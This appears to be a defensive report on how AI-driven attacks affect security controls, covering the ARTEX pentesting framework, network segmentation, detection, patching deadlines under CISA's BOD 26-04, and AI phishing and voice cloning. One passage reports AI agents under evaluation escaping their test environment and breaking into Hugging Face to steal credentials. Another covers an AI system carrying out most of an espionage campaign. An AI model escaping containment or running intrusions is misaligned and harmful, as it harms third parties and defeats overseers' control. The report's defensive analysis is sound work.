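The best-documented tool in recent real attacks is ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets language models carry out penetration tests with little human help. Its developer released it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The FBI warned on 13 November that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*).

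The AI hacking tool ARTEX was particularly effective against systems that organisations had overlooked, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. Attackers also used exposed cloud credentials and the trusted connections between companies and their suppliers. These are failures of ordinary controls, including keeping an inventory of systems, protecting credentials and limiting access, and small groups could exploit them on a large scale. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

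Most attempts in the largest known ARTEX campaign may have failed. In October, attackers who had compromised ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, tried to get into the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. iAfrica reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, about 7%. The count alone doesn't show which control, if any, protected the rest. They may have had better identity checks, or investigators may not have found every victim.

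News reports often blur the difference between an attempt and a breach. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the ConnectWise compromise enabled access to all 2,250 customers, but the FBI statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) mentions only login attempts. Reports of CrowdStrike's findings on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ even more. iAfrica reports at least nine victims among more than 200 targets, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. An assessor who based a success rate on the figure of 140 could badly overestimate how often controls fail.

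Most of the weaknesses behind these breaches would have existed without AI, but fewer attackers would have found them. The US agency CISA says AI attack frameworks use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more organisations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. AI agents can also examine a small company's forgotten web addresses and old software.

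AI had a more direct role in two other cases. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an AI system did 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets and people took part at only four to six decision points. In July 2026, agents under evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They obtained cloud credentials and moved into internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. No human attacker directed the intrusion, so AI was plainly the cause, but the controls that failed were again familiar: isolation, protection of credentials and separation between internal systems.

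### Segmentation

In April, ASD singled out segmentation as a useful defence. It assessed that models in AISI's tests often stalled on segmented or more complex networks and then needed further guidance from a person, especially at the boundary between office IT and operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial systems, but it got stuck in the office part. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model to be bad at attacking industrial systems. The attempt also did not test the boundary between the office and industrial systems, because the model stalled before reaching it. Mythos Preview did cross the four subnets of The Last Ones in its three complete attacks.

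The finding about what models can do was soon out of date. In May, AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The other seven failed, so such networks can slow an attacker down, but nobody was defending this one. A water plant operator can no longer assume that an AI attacker will stop at the office network.

A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models pass off their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is therefore better evidence about badly configured segmentation, which many organisations have, than about segmentation that works as designed. Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test attackers who start outside the network separately from those who start inside.

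AISI found a similar weakness in its own research platform. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, it let several models attack a copy of the platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. One model used less than £150 of tokens to find a five-step route into other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could understand the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

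Network segmentation can still protect a system when a path through it has been left open, if the attacker doesn't find that path. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company of 30 machines for an hour. It took data from the web servers and staff computers but never found the one open path to the databases. A stronger model or a longer attack might have found it. Segmentation is therefore most reliable where no path exists, and organisations can use AI agents to look for open paths before attackers do.

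### Detection

Detection has worked better than segmentation, mainly because today's AI attackers are noisy. The FBI noted that ARTEX produces traffic that may trigger alerts. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents at work for about a month, according to The Vanguard USA. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre also expects fast, methodical agents to run into decoys, which ordinary users have no reason to touch.

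Tests suggest that AI models' ability to evade detection has improved less than their other skills. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on network attack tasks and 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evasion scores are based on few tasks, because the set had only 22 challenges across three skills.

Two systems that would both count as monitoring in an audit can differ greatly in what they detect. In AISI's test on the copy of its own platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, detected unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take over credentials.

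Having a language model read every security log does not solve the problem. When Boboila and colleagues gave models raw logs, the best one was 3.7 times too slow to keep up. Only 3.8% of its alerts were correct, and running it for a year would have cost $37 million. Models could help only after conventional software had condensed the logs into a short list of suspicious signs.

The evidence on detection has a large gap because most of the attacking models had little reason to hide. AISI's early ranges did not penalise noisy attacks, and criminals who can finish in a few hours may not care about noise. A model told to be patient could behave differently. Haigh pointed out that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The range had no security team, so it also can't show whether one would catch a model.

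### Response time

An alert protects an organisation only if someone acts on it in time. After the first intrusion, the organisation must receive an alert, decide what to do and do it before the intruder reaches something valuable. Roth observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, but that the decision to take a live system offline can still take an hour.

If an alert takes 5 minutes, the decision an hour and the action another 5 minutes, the whole response takes 70 minutes. That would stop an ARTEX intrusion that needs nearly three hours. But Boboila and colleagues cite figures showing that intruders take 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to a second, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. These figures cover intrusions in general, so they don't measure the effect of AI, but they show that many organisations were already too slow before the newest models arrived.

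Hardening gives defenders more time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours in Zero Energy, long enough for even a slow security team to intervene if it noticed the attack. The model may have spent some of that time on analysis that left no trace on the network. The much older Opus 4.6 took 22 minutes to capture its first target on a weakly protected network.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, several of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, tested whether AI could respond fast enough. They placed AI defenders in two simulated networks while Opus 4.6 attacked for an hour. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured when Opus 4.6 also defended.

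| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending a single machine helped little because the attacker went around it. On the small network, a second web server had the same flaw as the defended one. The defenders with full coverage won by locking down every machine before the attacker could establish itself. This took only minutes, and the defender that controlled all 30 machines cost $1.31 to run.

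The score for that success doesn't account for the disruption the defenders caused. On the larger network, their firewall rules made every server unreachable. A hospital that did this would block patients as well as attackers from its appointment website. The defenders also had administrative access to everything from the start, and they faced a model that AISI's tests had shown to be weaker than Mythos Preview.

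On two more realistic networks, defenders had a 30-minute head start. Opus 4.6 as defender reduced the number of compromised machines from 16 to none on one network, and by 45% on the other. A smaller model defending the second network detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out, so the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

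Boboila and colleagues tried a more cautious design on two test networks that included industrial equipment. Fixed rules dealt with clear threats immediately, and a language model handled ambiguous ones. When an attacker kept returning with a stolen credential, the rules alone kept ending its sessions, while the combined system restricted the credential itself. In another attack, the rules alone lost all five protected assets and the combined system lost none. The researchers excluded attackers who change tactics in response to the defence.

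Some responses are also unsafe to automate. Resetting the main administrator password can break services all over a network, because old copies of it remain in settings that nobody has listed. David Chismon, the chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's NCSC, expects automated defence to lag behind automated attack because attackers need not worry about breaking things. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to identify and automate the lowest-risk actions.

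CISA also recommends deciding in advance who may contain an attack, which shortens B without any new technology. A hospital might let software disconnect a single office computer at any hour, while giving a named person on each shift the authority to disconnect the patient records system.

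## Are patching deadlines still short enough?

Patching deadlines are the clearest example so far of a government changing a security control because of AI. In June 2026 the US cyber agency CISA gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network. Like the monthly deadline, the new one works only if attackers usually need more time than it allows, and it protects only the organisations that can meet it.

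### A race between exploit and patch

The time attackers need, T, differs from flaw to flaw, so it helps to treat it as random. Take a hypothetical model in which attackers who do not yet have a working exploit are equally likely to finish one on any day after the patch comes out. T then follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is m days and a company installs the patch after D days, the chance that a working exploit exists before the company has patched is

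1 − e^(−D/m).

The average number of days the company is exposed per flaw, counting zero whenever it wins the race, is D − m(1 − e^(−D/m)).

| Mean time to exploitation (m) | Time to patch (D) | Chance of exposure | Average days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 15 days | 22% | 1.7 |
| 5 days | 15 days | 95% | 10.2 |
| 5 days | 3 days | 45% | 0.7 |
| 5 days | 30 hours | 22% | 0.1 |

If m falls from 60 days to 5, a company that patches after 15 days goes from losing 22% of races to losing nearly all of them. A company that patches at the payment-card industry's one-month limit would lose 99.8%, and one that patches after three days would lose 45%. Because the chance of losing depends only on the ratio of D to m, the company would have to patch within 30 hours to get back to 22%.

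The three-day limit does better when exposure is measured in days, because the company is exposed for less time on average than it was before attackers sped up. The chance of exposure is the better guide for a website that criminals can find and attack within hours of having an exploit, while the number of days matters more for a system that attackers come across only now and then. Neither figure measures the chance of a break-in, since an attacker still has to reach the company and get past its other controls.

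### How soon attackers strike

Published measurements of the time to exploitation range from 80 days to less than zero. Data from the security company VulnCheck put the median at 80 days for flaws in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Rapid7, another security company, found an average of three days in the third quarter, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week of disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). The Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, put the 2026 average at just over a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives Mandiant's estimate for 2025 as minus seven days, meaning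 that attackers struck, on average, a week before the patch existed.

The trackers disagree largely because they count different flaws. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only just begun to use, while Rapid7's figure covers 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity. Mandiant's average is below zero because it includes flaws that attackers used in secret before the software's maker could fix them. The Zero Day Clock counts only flaws known to have been exploited. Its newest figure is probably too low, because a flaw published this year and first exploited next year isn't in the data yet. The Clock's forecast that the average will eventually fall to one minute extends the same trend.

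The full distribution of times from a flaw's publication to its first known attack is more useful than any average. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws. Attackers exploited 23% of them on or before the day of publication, when no deadline could have helped. For another 15%, the first known attack came 1 to 31 days after publication, and for the remaining 61% it came later, sometimes by more than four years. If a company already patches everything within a month, patching faster can therefore help only with the 15%. Those flaws could still account for much of the harm, because the percentages count a flaw with one victim the same as a flaw with thousands.

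The VulnCheck data also fit the exponential model badly. With a median of 80 days, the model would put 24% of first attacks in the first 31 days and 4% after more than a year, but the actual shares were 39% and 30%. Attackers exploit some flaws at once and others only years later, so an assessor should estimate m separately for each kind of system, starting with servers that face the internet.

AI explains little of the long-term decline. Mandiant's average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. That was before AI models could reliably write exploits, and Kutscher does not think breaches in 2025 were the direct result of AI either. Even in the third quarter of 2026, only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked mentioned AI as an operational part of an attack. The true share may be higher,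 because investigators who find an exploit can't always tell whether a model wrote it.

A patching deadline of three days from the security advisory would have been just short enough to protect organisations from one AI-assisted campaign, but 14 days might have been too long. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, found that the attacker started building exploits for PaperCut, a print-management program, four days after the August 2026 advisory. The attacker compromised the first real victim less than four hours later and eventually compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window*.

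A three-day patching deadline would have been far too long for PHP2Shell, a flaw published in October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) reports that Amazon detected an exploitation attempt four days before the flaw was disclosed, and that the first attempts after disclosure came 19 minutes later.

### Exploits built from published patches

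Laboratory tests suggest that attackers could move much faster than most do. Working back from a patch to the flaw it repairs used to be slow. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much AI models speed up exploit development. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*, it took about twelve hours to build all eight and finished the first within an hour of the patch becoming public.

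That first exploit was ready 18 days before Mozilla shipped the Firefox version containing the patch. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a code change before users can install it. A company's patching deadline starts only when the update arrives, and only Mozilla can shorten the wait before that. Mozilla recently moved its minor updates from monthly to weekly.

The Windows test was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview used 21 patches to build eight complete attacks that give a restricted user account full control of the machine. Each attack cost about $2,000. All eight were ready before Microsoft's automatic update service would have patched a single device, and the service takes seven days to reach 90% of registered devices.

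Many companies decide which patches can wait based on the software maker's estimate of how likely each flaw is to be exploited. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full attack on one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Anthropic argues that such ratings reflect what human researchers can do and will have to change.

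Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so attackers could not readily use it. Opus 4.8, the best of the other models tested, built two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows attack. But restricting access gives defenders only limited time. The AI Security Institute estimates that openly available models trail the leading ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so by that estimate comparable models would be openly available before the end of 2026.

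A real campaign has other stages too, so the laboratory times are a lower limit. They are still a sensible basis for deadlines on internet-facing systems, because records of past attacks mostly reflect older tools. An organisation that waits for records of attacks with newer tools will shorten its deadline too late.

### How long organisations take

CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of software flaws that attackers have exploited. Organisations have most reason to patch these flaws quickly, yet they fully remediated only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to full resolution rose to 43 days. CISA took these figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. In the exponential model, a company that patches after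 43 days has a 51% chance of exposure even if attackers need 60 days on average.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, and its own analysis gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. The 43-day figure appears to measure full resolution, which also depends on the slowest machines. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, so 43 days is the better value for D.

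*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that staff were no slower than before, with the nine-day median holding steady, and that organisations closed more flaws than ever. But the number of cases (one flaw on one machine) grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of cases were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. Abbasi concludes that no increase in staff or tools will close the gap and that software has to do the patching by itself. Qualys sells such software, but the figures support the narrower point that extra effort has not kept up with volume.

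Most of this happened before the newest AI models could have contributed. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), Verizon's data end in October 2025, and by then exploiting flaws had already overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report.

### CISA's new deadlines

With Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, CISA stopped giving every flaw in the KEV catalogue the same kind of deadline. The previous rule allowed 14 days for recent flaws and six months for those with identifiers from before its introduction in 2021, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as one reason for the change, and sets the urgency of each patch by four questions:

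- Exposure: can outsiders reach the system from a public network?
- Known exploitation: is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Automation: can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Impact: does the exploit give total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for each flaw. An agency must answer the first itself, which requires an accurate list of its own systems.

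News reports differ on when the three-day limit applies. CyberScoop gave the example of a flaw that meets all four criteria, while Federal News Network reported that three are enough. The directive's table has 16 rows, one for each combination of answers, and CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* reproduces all of them. Any three criteria are enough. The rows reduce to this:

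| Criteria met | Deadline |
|---|---|
| All four | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Any three | 3 days; forensic triage if known exploitation and total control are among them |
| Any two | 14 days, but 60 days for automation with total control |
| Known exploitation only | 14 days |
| Exposure only, or automation only | 60 days |
| Total control only, or none | Next scheduled major upgrade |

Forensic triage means checking whether an intruder got in before the agency applied the patch. This is necessary because a patch fixes the vulnerability but does not remove an intruder who has already exploited it. CISA's guidance recommends collecting evidence before patching, since a restart can erase the machine's memory. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, staff collect the evidence and apply critical patches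 within 24 hours of the KEV listing, and finish a report within 72 hours.

Suppose a hospital adopts the table voluntarily and learns of a flaw in its appointment website. Outsiders can reach the site, and attackers can automate the exploit and gain total control, but CISA has not listed the flaw. Three criteria apply, so the hospital has three days to patch. If it takes the site off the internet, only automation and total control remain, and the deadline becomes 60 days. Once CISA lists the flaw, three criteria apply even if the site is offline, so the hospital has three days to patch and must also check for intruders.

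Now suppose the hospital's patient records server, which outsiders can't reach, has a flaw. The exploit gives total control, but each attack takes manual work and CISA has not added the flaw to its KEV catalog, so the patch can wait for the next major upgrade. If CISA added the flaw, the hospital would have 14 days to patch it. If an AI model then made the exploit reliable enough to automate, the hospital would have three days and would also have to do forensic triage.

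CISA's real listings follow the same pattern. In August 2026, CISA set a three-day patching deadline for a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server and a two-week deadline for a 2015 flaw that helps only an attacker who already has access to the machine, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

A measured AI capability affects CISA's table through the automation question. CERT/CC defines automation as covering the first four stages of the attack chain, from reconnaissance to exploitation, so a model that reliably handles all four would change the answer for many flaws at once. FedRAMP's new rules (2026) already require cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence otherwise. An agency that applied this assumption to CISA's table would have to patch every flaw within 60 days at most, and could not leave any until the next upgrade.

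FedRAMP also moved the date its new rules become mandatory from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. It said monthly scans, which most of its certified services rely on, are insufficient. Providers that miss the deadline can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

### Can agencies comply?

CISA expects agencies to cope with the three-day deadline because it applies to few flaws. It analysed the flaws at one large civilian agency and found that 1% needed a patch within three days, while about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, hopes that agencies can free up time by deferring low-risk patches. He said that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because agencies could meet the longer deadline. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* attributes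 the percentages to federal agencies in general, but they describe only the agency that CISA analysed, which it did not name.

If one per cent of cases are due within three days, an agency with 200,000 open cases would still have 2,000 to close in that time. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today.

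Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, points out that the limit counts calendar days, so if a flaw is published on a Friday, the weekend counts towards the deadline. Large organisations often need a committee's approval before they change a live system. Few commercial scanners could use CISA's criteria when the directive came out, and older flaws often lacked the necessary data.

The law firm Wiley Rein considers the deadlines close to unrealistic. Its *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) also notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed. Both gaps matter because attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws in VulnCheck's data by the day the flaws were published. Agencies have to meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026, so there will soon be data on whether they can.

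### Why internal systems get longer

By CISA's design, a flaw on an internal system starts out meeting one fewer criterion. The agency explained in Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* that intruders already inside a network mostly don't need flaws in products. Instead, they log in with valid credentials and exploit weak settings. Patches don't stop that, so CISA recommends hardened settings, segmentation and phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication.

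This reasoning assumes that intruders will continue to find credentials easier to use than exploits. Anthropic's Windows results weaken this assumption somewhat, because each of the eight attacks gives full control to someone who already has an ordinary account, and $2,000 is little for a ransomware group. But a stolen password often costs nothing, and logging in with it looks like normal work. Cheap exploits will probably matter most on well-run networks, where exposed passwords are hard to find. Organisations with such networks have reason to patch their internal servers sooner than CISA requires. CISA plans to review the directive as conditions change.

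### The patch wave

Patching deadlines are getting shorter as the number of patches grows. The UK NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches that will address decades of technical debt, the backlog that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Mozilla put 271 security fixes into a single Firefox release. Microsoft broke its record for security updates on three monthly patch days in a row.

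Many more flaws found by AI may still be published. Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software with AI. VulnCheck could link only 126 published flaws to the programme, and attackers had exploited one of them. That is about 1%, roughly the share of all published flaws that attackers exploit, so flaws found by AI have not proved unusually dangerous so far. The low rate is weak evidence about the thousands of unpublished findings, because attackers have had no patches for them to study.

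Software makers are a bottleneck too. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes how reports of flaws are arriving faster than people can check them, which has led some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

Organisations can install many fixes in one update, so their work doesn't rise in proportion to the number of flaws. A company that updates Firefox once gets all 271 fixes, and testing that update takes much less time than testing 271 separate ones. But if one change in the update breaks something the company depends on, the company has to delay the other 270 fixes or accept the fault.

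Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises security chiefs to prepare for many urgent patches at once. Rich Mogull, who helped write the advice, compares this to several emergencies on the scale of the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a software component used all over the internet. Staff who can meet a patching deadline for one such flaw may be unable to meet it for five in the same week.

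Patching too quickly is also risky, because a faulty update can stop a system as completely as an attack can. In July 2024, a defective update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers, including many in hospitals. That update was not a patch for a flaw, but a faulty patch installed on every machine at once could cause similar crashes.

A rough calculation shows when testing is worth the delay. Suppose a company can patch in one day without tests or three days with them. With m at 5, skipping the tests cuts the chance of exposure from 45% to 18%. If 2% of exposures lead to a break-in, and each break-in costs $815,000, the figure for a successful attack in SaferAI's ransomware model, the company saves an average of about $4,400 per patch. If one patch in a hundred has a serious fault that tests would have caught, skipping them saves money overall only when the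 resulting outage would cost less than about $440,000. For an internal system with m at 60, the saving is about $530 per patch, and the limit on the outage's cost falls to about $53,000. The break-in and fault rates are invented, but under almost any figures the case for skipping tests is much stronger for exposed systems.

Organisations can also protect a system before they patch it by taking it offline, restricting who may connect, or filtering the traffic that carries the exploit. A web application firewall stopped at least one of the PaperCut attacks. FedRAMP allows providers to use such measures until a flaw is no longer reachable from the internet or open to automated attack. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) recommends removing unnecessary systems from the internet in advance, starting with administrators' login pages and old software.

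Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec recommends that organisations measure their mean time to mitigate instead of their mean time to patch. For an exposed system, it makes sense to limit both times. If the hospital can shield its appointment website within six hours, the chance that an exploit arrives first is about 5%, assuming m = 5, and staff can use the rest of the three days to test the patch. However, if the shield is a filter written in a hurry, it may miss a variant of the attack that the patch would have stopped.

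## Can people and identity checks still tell who is real?

Many attackers don't need an unpatched flaw because they can persuade someone to let them in. Several common controls against this assume that imitation is difficult. AI models can now write fluent personal messages, copy voices and generate video, so an assessor has to check how much each control depends on fakes being easy to spot.

| Control | Assumption | AI capability that tests it |
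|---|---|---|
| Phishing training | Fake messages contain signs that trained staff notice | Fluent messages that use personal details |
| Voice recognition, by people or software | Only the real person sounds like that person | Voice cloning from a short recording |
| Video calls | Nobody can fake a talking face live | Synthetic video in real time |
| Remote document checks | The camera is filming a real document and a real face | Forged images and video fed into the check |
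| CAPTCHAs | People can solve the puzzle and software can't | Image recognition, and agents that operate websites |

### How well AI-written phishing works

In a small trial, AI matched human experts at getting people to click on phishing emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searched the web for information about each target, then wrote and sent a personal email. The 101 participants, recruited mostly through universities, expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that anyone was tracking their clicks. An ordinary phishing email got 12% of its recipients to click. Emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails both got 54%, and AI emails that a person had improved got 56%.

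With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 54% is roughly 33% to 74%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), has the same figures, so they are not evidence about newer models despite the later date.

A much larger trial at a German university found lower click rates, and the human expert clearly outperformed the models. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted 7,741 staff as part of the university's regular phishing exercises. Small open models running on the researchers' own hardware built a profile from the web search results for each email address, then used it to write an email.

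| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the top row, which also counts emails that never arrived.)

Their conclusion that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate probably overstates its effect. Most people who received a generic email had no public information online, and such people seem to click less in general. Among staff with public information, about 7% clicked on the generic AI email and about 5% on the generic human one. Compared with those figures, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

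The cost difference is much larger. The researcher, a phishing specialist, spent seven minutes on each email, or about half an hour per click. At the salary in Google DeepMind's cost survey, each click cost roughly $120. The AI emails cost $0.03 each, or about $0.30 per click. AI was less persuasive than the expert, but it made personalized phishing cheap enough to send to everyone.

Stronger models would probably do better than the small ones in this trial. The university had also warned staff a week earlier that an exercise was coming, which may have made them more careful. About 6% of the people with the most public information fell for the AI emails, compared with 12–13% of those with less. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the personal details. Trimming staff web pages may therefore help less than expected, unless it removes nearly everything an attacker could use.

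Other studies find that AI-written phishing is convincing, though they measure different things. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a trial with 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails posing as internal messages worked as well as those written by communications professionals. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails. Ratings are weaker evidence than clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), for example, participants knew the messages were simulated phishing and only said what they would do, so the study does not estimate real success rates.

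Software filters vary even more than people do. When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails against the university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails in the test, though, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, too high for any office to tolerate. A company that wants to rely on such a filter has to test it on its own mail.

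### Training was weak before AI

The best evidence on phishing training comes from an eight-month experiment in 2023, in which UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation, sent its staff simulated phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results for 19,789 employees. The organisation had randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Employees who clicked on a link saw a lesson if they were in a training group, or only an error message if they were in the control group.

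Ho and colleagues found that phishing training cut the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The topic of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked in a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked in one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The researchers also found no link between how recently employees had completed their annual security training and how often they clicked.

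One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later. They may have been more careful to begin with. But employees who finished the non-interactive lessons did no better than those who didn't finish them, which suggests the interactive lessons taught people something.

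Training was therefore a weak control even against ordinary emails, and AI has weakened it somewhat further. An attacker who needs only one click hardly needs AI. If each recipient independently has a 4% chance of clicking, an attacker who emails 100 employees has a 98% chance of getting at least one click. At 10%, the chance is over 99.99%. Measuring only the marginal risk from AI would not show that training provided little protection to begin with.

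Telling staff about phishing may still be useful. Ho and colleagues' trial measured clicks, not whether trained staff reported suspicious emails sooner, and an early report can help a security team protect everyone else. But an organisation should not rely on training to stop phishing. Czybik and colleagues consider the most reliable protection to be technical controls, including multi-factor authentication, segmentation and limits on what each account can do.

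### Cloned voices

An employee who recognises the boss's voice on the phone is carrying out an identity check, even if no policy lists it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes tests by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners judged a cloned voice to belong to the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 80% figure is more relevant to a payments clerk, who is trying to recognise the boss rather than detect AI.

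People's accuracy at recognising cloned voices varies widely between studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews many studies in which it was 60% to 80%, but also one in which it averaged 42%. Native speakers have an advantage and training sessions can help, but an education in computing does not.

A small test with clips of scam calls had even worse results. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people each judged 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time. They were probably guessing. A separate analysis found that listeners could barely tell AI voices from human ones and leaned slightly towards answering "human", which can produce a score well below 50% if most of the clips were AI-generated. Participants with previous phishing education also got most clips wrong.

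Detecting a fake voice is probably harder on a real call than in these tests, because someone answering a call from a panicked colleague hasn't been warned, as laboratory participants have, that the voice may be fake. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* cites evidence that prior information about possible fakes and audio quality both affect how well people detect them.

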